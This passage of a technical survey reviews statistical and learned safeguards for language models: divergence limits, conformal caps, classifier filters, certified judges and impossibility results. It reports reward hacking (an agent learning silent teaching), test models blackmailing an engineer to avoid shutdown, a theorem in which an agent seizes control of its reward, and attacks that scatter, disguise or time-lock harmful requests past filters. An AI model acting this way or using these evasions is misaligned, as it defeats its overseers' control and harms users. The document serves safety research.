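So far, someone has had to choose $n$, $q$ or the cap by hand. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from the level of risk that the operator will accept and calculate a cap from the reference model's past behaviour. Their system samples from

$$M(y\mid x)=\frac{\min\{L(y\mid x),\,c\,G(y\mid x)\}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the distribution that the smooth acceptance rule produces with unlimited attempts. When $c$ is large, the working model proposes candidates, and when $c$ is small it is more efficient for the reference model to do so.

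To choose the cap $c$, the operator collects outputs from the reference model and records the harm each one caused, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each candidate cap, the program weights every recorded output by its probability under the capped system divided by its probability under the reference model. The weighted average harm estimates the capped system's risk. The program adds one imaginary output with the largest possible weight and a harm of 1, to allow for the next, unseen case. It tries caps in increasing order and keeps the last one before the estimate first exceeds the operator's tolerance $\alpha$.

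Suppose there are 1,000 recorded outputs, 10 of them harmful, and $\alpha$ is 5%. At one cap, the harmful outputs have a total weight of 20, all outputs have a total weight of 1,000, and the largest possible weight is 4. The estimate is $(20+4)/(1{,}000+4)=2.4\%$, so the program tries a larger cap. If the harmful weight then rises to 45 and the largest possible weight to 25, while the total stays at 1,000, the estimate is $(45+25)/(1{,}000+25)=6.8\%$. This is above $\alpha$, so the program keeps the previous cap.

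Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected harm is at most $\alpha+\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ measures the relative change in the chosen cap when one recorded output is replaced. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the limit is just under 6%. The theorem assumes exact weights, but these require too much computation in practice, so the program estimates them.

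The amount of data also limits the cap. Even if none of 1,000 recorded outputs was harmful, a 5% tolerance would allow a weight of at most about 53. A tolerance of one in a million would require about a million recorded outputs, all harmless, even for a system that hardly departs from the reference model.

The experiments used much looser tolerances. In one, a 14-million-parameter language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem modelled on the design of biological molecules. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the problem's rules. The calibrated cap controlled the rate of violations, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no cap, probably because the system wasted fewer trials. In a second experiment, the method chose training data for three prediction tasks and kept violations at the 20% target. A third, on medical questions, used a related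 method that involved no likelihood ratio to remove doubtful claims from finished answers.

These guarantees are averages over the contexts in which the system operates, and they assume that the mix of contexts doesn't change. A system with a 5% risk could fail every time on a particular 5% of prompts, and an attacker who found those prompts could send only those.

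## Fine-tuning with a penalty for leaving the reference model

Best-of-$n$ selects high-scoring answers without changing the model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward model or an automatic check scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the same model before this stage of training.

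*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the goal of training as

$$\max_M\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim M(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,G(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ is the distribution of training prompts, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice the program estimates the penalty token by token, as $\beta$ times the log likelihood ratio of each token the model has just written.

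The exact solution has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives with a Lagrange multiplier:

$$M^*(y\mid x)=\frac{G(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it. An output with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability after fine-tuning. For any other output, the ratio of its probability after fine-tuning to its probability under the reference model grows exponentially with its reward.

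Suppose one answer in a million has a reward of 1 because of a flaw in the reward model, and all the others have a reward of 0.5. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal model gives the flawed answer 0.015% of the time. With $\beta=0.05$ it does so 2.2% of the time, and with $\beta=0.03$, 95%. Rewards between 0 and 1 limit the ratio of an answer's probability under the optimal model to its probability under the reference model to $e^{1/\beta}$, but at $\beta=0.03$ that still allows a ratio of 48 bits. The limit also applies only to the exact solution, which training only approximates.

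### The average ratio and the largest ratio

Suppose the reference model produces some disastrous kind of output with probability $2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion. Training raises this to 5% and scales everything else down by a factor of 0.95. The disastrous outputs now have a log ratio of 35.7 bits, and the rest have a log ratio of −0.07 bits. The KL divergence is the average,

$$0.05\times35.7-0.95\times0.07\approx1.7\text{ bits}.$$

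A limit of 2 bits on the max divergence would cap the probability of the same event at $2^{-38}$, about 14 billion times smaller than 5%. The table gives the highest probability that each kind of limit allows.

| Event under the reference model | KL divergence of 2 bits | Max divergence of 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{-20}$ | 12.8% | $2^{-18}$ |
| $2^{-40}$ | 5.8% | $2^{-38}$ |
| $2^{-1000}$ | 0.2% | $2^{-998}$ |

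Making the event rarer under the reference model helps far less with a KL limit than with a max-divergence limit. If the event has probability 2^-n under the reference model, the highest probability the fine-tuned model can give it falls roughly as 1/n under a KL limit, but exponentially in n under a max-divergence limit.

The training objective also averages over prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger phrase, and the model always responds to it with an output that has reference probability $2^{-40}$, the divergence is 40 bits on those prompts, which adds 0.04 bits to the average. Prompts that never occur in training contribute nothing to the penalty, but an attacker can still use them.

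Averaging over tokens has a similar effect. *The Weakest Link* (2026), a paper on training a small model to imitate a larger one's reasoning, points out that an average limit of $d$ over $T$ steps allows a single step to deviate by $Td$. With 1,000 tokens and a limit of 0.01 nats per token, one token could use 10 nats, enough to make a token with a one-in-22,000 chance certain. The paper's stricter rule applies the limit to the average over every opening stretch of the text. This prevents large early deviations, but the thousandth token can still use 10 nats if the previous 999 used none, much as unused budget in Anchored Decoding can allow copying later.

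### When the reward is wrong

Developers use the penalty mainly to limit the damage from errors in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that the penalty can fail completely if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that under the reference model, the reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. Rewards above a million then have probability $10^{-12}$. Raising that probability to $10^{-5}$ adds at least 10 to the average reward and about 0.0002 bits to the KL divergence. If those extreme rewards are errors, the model's score can grow without limit while its answers get no better.

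Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, and neither appeared to be heavy-tailed. They searched for token sequences with high rewards, and the best one they found was so improbable under Llama 2 that using it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02. They also prove that the penalty works if the errors in the reward have light tails and are independent of true quality, though they doubt that independence holds in practice.

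A penalty that weights large ratios more heavily would address the problem more directly. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting a suitable Rényi divergence keeps the reward from growing without bound. There is little evidence on how well such penalties work in training. The developers of *SpatialThinker* (2025), a model that answers questions about pictures, tried a chi-squared penalty in one test. It did worse than a KL penalty and, on several tasks, worse than no penalty.

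Some developers have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025) leaves it out when training models to reason at length, because such models have to move far from where they started. It also replaces the reward model with an automatic check of the final answer. In the experiments in *APO* (2025), a model trained without the penalty did better on the reasoning tasks it was trained for and worse on general benchmarks. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. The penalty then measures distance from that copy, so the final model can end up far from the original reference.

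### A reference model that only imitates people

Even a strict penalty keeps a model close only to its reference, which may be a poor copy of the people the developers trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem. (This is Michael Cohen, not the Cohen who analysed the copyright definition.) Suppose trusted people never press a certain button, but a model trained to imitate them presses it 1% of the time. An agent that also presses it 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people. Using max divergence doesn't help, because the fault is in the reference model.

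Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that could be generating the people's actions. It gives a program of $n$ bits a prior weight of $2^{-n}$, so simple explanations count for more. For any program that predicts the people well, a second program can make the same predictions until some event $E$ occurs, then choose actions that earn the agent nearly the maximum reward. The second program needs $\Delta$ extra bits to describe the reward, the event and how close to the maximum to aim.

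If $E$ has never happened, both programs have predicted the past equally well, so past data cannot separate them. When $E$ does happen, the imitator therefore assigns a probability of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ to switching to maximising reward. The agent can make that switch permanently with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about $\Delta$ bits, even if the people would never have behaved that way. Cohen and colleagues worry that the surest way to maximise reward may be to seize control of whatever sets it.

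More training data helps very little. It helps only by including simple events that had not happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that still has not happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem is also relevant to likelihood filters. Suppose $\Delta$ is 30 bits and the imitator gives the switch a probability of $2^{-30}$. A KL budget of 15 bits allows the agent to switch half the time, while a max-divergence limit of 15 bits caps the probability of switching at about 1 in 33,000. But a max-divergence limit of 30 bits would allow the agent to switch every time. A worst-case limit improves on a KL budget only if it is small compared with the improbability, in bits, of the harmful behaviour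 under the reference model.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real model behaves like this by having an agent play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open model with no fine-tuning, played the student and was also the agent's reference model. For each of the student's replies, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

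A constant penalty per token proved hard to tune. A weak penalty had no effect once the agent found a high-reward strategy, and a strong one kept the agent from learning anything. Cohen and colleagues instead built the agent so that its KL divergence over a whole conversation could not exceed a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats.

The agents learned to send empty messages as the teacher. These tended to produce empty replies, which the classifier rated as neutral, for a dependable reward of 0.5. When allowed 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, an agent used most of them in the first few turns, after which Mixtral also predicted more empty messages. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. When allowed 10 nats, the agents used nearly all of them on the same change and had moderate success.

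GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts and preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time. In longer conversations, the 10-nat agents were silent as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agents were silent more often, even though the same budget had to cover more tokens. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

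A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations looks like this, so they infer that the agent was further from the training data than from Mixtral. This inference depends on a guess about the data. The experiment shows that an agent can lock a reference model into a simple, odd pattern while incurring only a small penalty. It doesn't test the step in the theorem that links simplicity to maximal reward, because silence is simple for other reasons.

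### A pessimistic reference model

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to replace the imitator's best guess with a cautious one. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the smallest probability that any of these models assigns to it. Suppose three plausible models give "send the email" probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, and "wait" probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 1. The imitator then sends the email with probability 0, waits with probability 0.7, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.3.

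Unlike CP-Δ, the imitator doesn't rescale these minimums to sum to 1. If the set includes the correct model of the people, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they would, so it gives zero probability to an action they would never take. Any limit on the agent's divergence from the imitator then also limits its divergence from the people, and the same argument works for max divergence.

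The operator can make the set large enough to include the correct model with high probability, but a larger set leads to more requests for help. These requests eventually become rare, because the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over unlimited time. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a realistic model. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the set, but where mistakes could be catastrophic, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on such a group without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

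### Teaching a model to stay on its subject

Fine-tuning can also keep a chatbot on its subject, as VALID does. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared several ways of doing this. In one test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to handle six kinds of language task, such as summarising news, and to refuse mathematics and programming. They also tested it on kinds of request that were not in the training data.

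Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on correct answers to wanted requests and a fixed refusal for unwanted ones. DPO, which one version of PRISM also uses, trained the model on the same answers in pairs. Circuit breakers, a method originally designed for dangerous requests, scrambled the model's internal state when it processed an unwanted request. The probe was a small, separate classifier that used the model's internal state to determine whether to refuse.

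| Method | Quality on wanted tasks (0 to 1) | Wanted requests refused | Unwanted requests refused, kinds in training | Unwanted requests refused, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.25 | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.46 | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| DPO | 0.21 | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.25 | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 0.46 | 7% | 100% | 54% |
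| Probe | – | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Supervised fine-tuning nearly doubled the quality of the model's work, and the fine-tuned model almost never refused a wanted request. VALID had to reject at least 10% of good medical answers to stop most off-topic ones, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. But the fine-tuned model refused only 28% of the new kinds of request, fewer than the model did without fine-tuning and with just an instruction in its prompt. When the two task groups swapped roles, the fine-tuned model refused 52%.

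Training on more kinds of unwanted requests improved this considerably, and Yunis and colleagues recommend fine-tuning when such examples are available. But they found circuit breakers more robust against deliberate attacks, possibly because fine-tuning and DPO changed the model's internal state only near the end of the prompt, which may make the change easier for an attacker to get around.

Delcourt, Baek and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller tests on Llama 3.2 models, which they tried to restrict to science and mathematics questions. Instructions were fragile, and fine-tuning lowered accuracy on other subjects only modestly, but classifiers reading the models' internal state distinguished science and mathematics questions from others more than 90% of the time.

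### How far alignment training carries over

An operator who relies on fine-tuning needs the trained behaviour to extend to situations that nobody anticipated. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with older versions of Claude, Anthropic's model family. It tested the models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

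Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant resisted temptations very similar to those in the tests. Misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons, it fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such answers lowered it to about 1%. But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. They consider such training risky because it makes the tests less able to reveal a problem that is still there.

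Training on conversations in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice generalized better than training on cases similar to the tests. Three million tokens of these conversations matched the improvement from 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model also did better in the audits. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave, and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Later models scored 0% on these tests, but Kutasov and colleagues write that this does not guarantee safety in other situations.

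The proposed explanation for the original failures is that safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so when the model had tools and a task to carry out, it reverted to behavior learned in its earlier training on general text. A ratio limit relies on the reference model behaving well in each setting, rather than on the working model having learned to do so.

Other findings from 2026 also differ on how well alignment training generalizes. Writing on behalf of a research team at Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures,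 including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods still worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Researchers already knew how to measure these failures, which makes them the easier cases.

Training data can also have effects that its designers did not intend. Engels and Nanda of Google DeepMind report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) that deleting bad examples from fine-tuning data often fails to remove the bad behaviour. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed a tendency to blackmail, while deleting those examples did not. Li, Wichers and colleagues found in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values depending on the documents they trained on beforehand.

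### Served models and copied weights

Fine-tuning has practical advantages over a likelihood filter. It changes which answers the model tends to write, so the model can decline a request politely or offer a safe alternative, whereas a filter can only reject the finished text. It adds no computation per answer. A fine-tuned model also takes the question into account, which VALID's reference model can't do.

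The effects of this training also stay with the weights when someone copies them. A filter is a separate program that the operator runs around the model, and it protects only people who use the operator's service. Anyone who downloads or steals the working model can run it without the filter, so the filter's guarantee doesn't cover what others do with weights that a company releases.

But fine-tuning often gives copied weights only shallow protection. Delcourt and colleagues cite research showing that people can often recover harmful knowledge from fine-tuned models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that had gone through unlearning for cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone with the weights can keep trying to recover it without the operator seeing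 the attempts.

### Fine-tuning the model that proposes

An operator can fine-tune the working model and still filter its answers without invalidating the filter's bound. Fine-tuning can reduce rejections by bringing the working model closer to the reference model. Emde and colleagues instead narrowed the gap by training their medical reference model on Llama's answers.

The KL divergence limits how many candidates a filter will reject. If it is $K$ bits on a prompt, the hard rule with a cap of $2^k$ rejects at most a fraction $(K+0.54)/k$ of them. The 0.54 allows for outputs with negative log ratios, which can lower the average by at most that much. With $K=2$ and $k=20$, the filter rejects no more than 13% of candidates. The bound assumes that the filter and the training penalty use the same reference model and that both give it the prompt.

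In the earlier example, training raised the probability of a disastrous event from $2^{-40}$ to 5%. If each disastrous output has the same log ratio of 35.7 bits, a filter with a 20-bit cap rejects them all on that prompt and passes everything else. The filter rejects a single attempt 5% of the time, and it rejects three attempts in a row on about one in 8,000 requests. On any other prompt where the reference model gives the event a probability of $2^{-40}$, the chance of releasing a disastrous output in three attempts is at most $3\times2^{20}\times2^{-40}$, or about three in a million.

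The choice of reference model determines which harms this combination limits. The model from just before reinforcement learning is convenient because it is fluent and the ratios are small. A filter that uses it can block strange behaviour that the reward encouraged, such as the teacher's silence. It can't block a poison recipe that the model would already have given before that training, because both models give the recipe similar probabilities and its ratio is close to 1. Limiting that harm requires a reference model that is very unlikely to write the recipe. A more restricted model like this will usually raise the ratios of good answers too.

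## Classifier filters and the guarantees they can have

The usual output filter uses a classifier instead of comparing probabilities. The classifier is a second model that reads an answer, often together with the prompt, and scores how likely the answer is to be harmful. The system blocks the answer if the score is above a threshold. Some developers train a classifier on labelled examples. Others give a general-purpose model a written policy and have it reply "block" or "allow", which is called LLM-as-a-judge. Either kind can recognise a poison recipe from its content, even if the recipe's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

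### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic developed filters of this kind to keep Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a constitution, here a written description of permitted and forbidden content, to generate large amounts of training data. One classifier checked the prompt, and another checked the answer while Claude was writing it, so the system could stop the answer partway through.

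Anthropic built its constitutional classifiers mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. Its summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find one, but refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computation. An updated version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23% compared with the model without classifiers.

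*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes further testing that exposed two general weaknesses. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, or have the model answer in a disguised form that made sense only alongside the prompt. Such disguises also made the model less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%.

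The remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. VALID withholds the prompt from its reference model, but a classifier needs the prompt to interpret a disguised answer.

Running a larger classifier on everything increased computation by half, so Cunningham and colleagues added a first check that requires much less. In the final design, this check is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the working model's internal activations. The model has already computed these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The system averages the probe's score over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't block an answer.

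The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model. The system then used a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores. The two tended to make different mistakes, so together they caught more attacks than either did alone.

Testers competing for rewards tried to extract answers to eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The first row of the table is for their own implementation of the 2025 design.

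| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% more computation. The system refused one request in 2,000, including harmful requests that it was right to refuse, so the false refusal rate is probably lower.

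In about 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found an attack on the final system that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. The improvement over the older design is less certain than it looks from the table. At the older design's discovery rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The guarded models, and some of the questions and rewards, also differed between tests. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version in the third row, using automated tools and considerable effort.

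### Limiting the error rate on similar data

Red-teaming shows only that the attacks people tried have failed. An operator can get a guarantee about untried attacks by assuming they come from the same distribution as a set of test attacks. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a judging model. It searches for instructions that make the judge pass as many harmless inputs as possible while keeping its missed-attack rate below a chosen limit.

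Their simpler procedure, CPS, generates 20 candidate sets of instructions and tests each one on labelled attacks that played no part in writing them. It then computes a Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact upper confidence limit on a proportion. To keep the overall chance of a false certificate below 10%, each of the 20 bounds must hold with 99.5% confidence. If a candidate catches all of 149 test attacks, its bound is the rate $r$ at which

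$$(1-r)^{149}=0.005,$$

or 3.5%. CPS keeps the candidates whose bounds are below the limit and picks the one that passes the most harmless inputs.

CPS could not certify anything in four of 12 settings. A second procedure, CRISP, succeeded in all 12 by rewriting the instructions in response to earlier results. It limits how much information about the protected test set reaches the search, so repeated use doesn't invalidate the statistics. The table gives CRISP's results on new data with GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. The attacks were prompt injections, which are attempts to override a system's instructions, either from inside a document or directly in a user's message.

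| Limit on missed attacks | Documents: attacks missed | Documents: harmless inputs passed | Messages: attacks missed | Messages: harmless inputs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 78% | 4% | 94% |
| 20% | 14% | 85% | 5% | 99% |
| 30% | 18% | 89% | 9% | 100% |

Jawad and colleagues also repeated the document test on 50 random divisions of the data, with a limit of 20% and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. CRISP certified a judge in 49 of them, and all 49 stayed within the limit on the held-out data.

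These limits are far looser than most likelihood bounds. Certifying a missed-attack rate of one in a million at the same confidence would take about 5.3 million test attacks, and the judge would have to catch every one. The guarantee, like the one for the calibrated cap of Prinster and colleagues, is an average over a fixed mix of inputs. The judge always gives the same verdict on the same input, so an attacker who finds one attack that works can reuse it indefinitely.

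In a separate test, Jawad and colleagues allowed up to 100 variations of each of 30 attacks. CRISP with a 10% limit let through no more than two of the 30 (7%), while two judges with instructions optimised only for accuracy let through about 80%. This is encouraging, but two successes in 30 are compatible with a true rate of nearly 20%, and the guarantee doesn't cover repeated attempts.

### When the filter defines the harm

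*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies a complete system instead of a judge. A guard model checks the working model's text after each claim, which is roughly a sentence. If the guard flags the text, the system deletes that claim and generates another.

To certify the system, the operator runs it on $N$ calibration prompts and averages the harm scores of its answers. If the average is $\hat r$, one upper limit is the value $r>\hat r$ that solves

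$$\hat r\ln\frac{\hat r}{r}+(1-\hat r)\ln\frac{1-\hat r}{1-r}=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the limit is wrong. The left side is the KL divergence between two biased coins. With 500 prompts, an average of 5% and $\delta=0.05$, the limit is about 7.8%. Kang and colleagues also compute a limit from the binomial distribution and use whichever is lower.

They tested Llama models on harmful requests with added text that another program had optimised to jailbreak the models. Every certified setting stayed below the target risk of 10%. An answer took about seven seconds, or under five when the system stored earlier computations. Generating ten answers and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds.

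The main weakness is that the harm score comes from a guard model and equals one minus the probability it gives to "safe". The guarantee therefore limits only this score. If the guard classifies advice to take a dangerous dose as safe, the error lowers the certified risk. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends on the quality of the classifier. New kinds of attack can also invalidate the certificate, as in Jawad and colleagues' work.

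Another of their theorems appears to be wrong. Under this theorem, deleting and rewriting single claims gives the same distribution of answers as rejecting whole answers until the guard accepts one. The earlier example, in which a rule permits everything after B but only 1% of what follows A, is a counterexample if the guard accepts both openings. The system keeps whichever opening it has written and retries only the next claim, so its answers start with A as often as the unguarded model's. This error doesn't affect the risk limit, which depends only on how the system scored on the calibration prompts.

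### Proofs about a classifier's internal space

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, try to prove that a classifier catches every text in a region, including texts that nobody has tested. A classifier converts a text into a list of numbers, $x$. In the classifiers they study, the last layer computes a weighted sum, $w\cdot x+b$, and a function $\sigma$ converts it into a score between 0 and 1. Kezins and colleagues collect these lists for known harmful texts and draw a box around them, with lower and upper limits $l_i$ and $u_i$ on each coordinate. Because $\sigma$ always increases, the lowest score in the box is at a corner, where the weighted sum is

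$$z_{\min}=\sum_i\min(w_il_i,\,w_iu_i)+b.$$

If $\sigma(z_{\min})$ is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. Suppose two coordinates have weights 2 and −1, with $b=0$ and a threshold of 0.5. If the first coordinate ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1, then $z_{\min}=2-1=1$ and the lowest score is 0.73, which proves that the classifier flags the whole box. If the first coordinate could be as low as 0.2, the lowest score would be 0.35 and the classifier would miss part of the box.

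Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers to detect toxic language and drew boxes using 10,000 toxic texts. Every arrangement of boxes had a hole, partly because the classifiers failed on some of those texts, giving them scores as low as 0.002. Running the classifiers on the texts would have been enough to reveal these failures. A box can also include points that no text produces, so a hole may not correspond to a usable attack.

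The researchers then replaced the boxes with bell-shaped distributions fitted to the same points and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would flag. In the table, separation is the probability that a toxic text scores higher than a harmless one.

| Classifier built from | Separation on test texts | Flagged at the usual threshold | Flagged at a threshold that caught every toxic test text |
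|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.956 | 55% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 0.823 | 90% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 80% | 80% |

The classifier that did worst on real texts had the highest certified share at the usual threshold, so this share is a poor guide to how much toxic text a classifier will catch. The share describes the fitted distribution, which may not match the texts that users write.

Even a box without holes would cover only texts whose points land inside it, and the single box for the Llama classifier contained 23% of new toxic texts. The proof also covers only the last layer, so it can't rule out a rewording that moves a harmful text out of the box.

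### Bounds for one prompt

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* gives upper and lower bounds on the probability of a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. The upper bound comes from sampling answers and applying the Clopper–Pearson method. This requires independent samples and a way to label answers as harmful, such as a word list, a classifier or a human reviewer.

For the lower bound, a program explores the tree of possible answers token by token. Whenever it finds a harmful beginning, it adds that beginning's probability to a running total and stops exploring that branch. This relies on the assumption that no continuation can make a harmful beginning harmless. If the program finds two separate harmful beginnings with probabilities of $3\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-7}$, the probability of a harmful answer is at least $4\times10^{-7}$. The program uses the model's activations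 to choose which branches to explore, and a bad choice can weaken the bound but not make it false.

In one test, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and any answer that contained one of three chemical names counted as harmful. Sampling 1,000 tokens at the normal temperature produced no harmful answer, which gave an upper bound of 5.2% on the probability of one, with 95% confidence. With the same budget, the tree search proved that this probability was at least $4\times10^{-7}$. The search can prove that a model can give a harmful answer even when sampling finds none, but only the upper bound supports a claim of safety. Each new prompt needs its own test.

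A likelihood filter whose reference model takes no prompt needs only one such test, for $G(F)$. A high enough lower bound on $G(F)$ would show that the reference model produces forbidden text too often for the event bound to be useful.

### Policies that no algorithm can decide

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce any finite text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one exactly when some algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids.

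A filter can enforce a list of banned phrases without error, but this may be impossible for a rule about what programs do. Suppose a policy forbids programs that delete a user's files. If we add a command that deletes the files to the end of a program that only calculates, the new program breaks the rule exactly when the original finishes. A perfect filter could therefore determine whether any such program finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this. For such a policy, every filter misjudges infinitely many outputs, and one that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs.

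These errors may still be extremely rare in practice. For any distribution of outputs, a filter that passes only a long enough finite list of permitted texts would never release anything forbidden and would rarely block anything permitted. However, no general algorithm can produce these lists for an undecidable policy. If outputs have a maximum length, the number of possible texts is finite, so a perfect filter exists in principle. A program that supervises the running code can also enforce the rule exactly if it sees and can stop every attempt to delete a file.

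The same theorem applies to a likelihood test, so it can't perfectly separate permitted from forbidden outputs under an undecidable policy either. But its guarantee, the event bound, holds even if no algorithm can decide what belongs to $F$. Undecidability instead makes $G(F)$ harder to estimate, because someone has to label the reference model's samples. An operator can keep the estimate cautious by counting unresolved samples as harmful.

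### Harm hidden from efficient filters

Filtering can also take too much computation even if a perfect filter exists. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves this under standard assumptions from cryptography. Its main tool is a time-lock puzzle, a message that is quick to lock but takes a long, fixed amount of computation to open. Opening one version requires squaring a number $t$ times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number $n$. Only someone who knows the prime factors of $n$ has a shortcut.

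To get past filters that check prompts, Ball and colleagues hide a harmful request in such a puzzle and encode the puzzle in the wording of an ordinary-looking prompt. A working model built for this attack solves the puzzle and follows the request. A filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one if the filter runs much faster than the model. An output filter may still block the answer if the answer is easy to recognise as harmful.

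A language model normally uses random numbers to choose its words. Ball and colleagues describe a corrupted model that uses a locked message instead, so its answers look just like those of a harmless model. No efficient output filter can tell the two models' answers apart, even if the filter runs longer than the model. The proof counts an answer as harmful because of the message locked inside it, so it shows that undetectable harm is possible in principle, but not that ordinary poison recipes are hard to detect.

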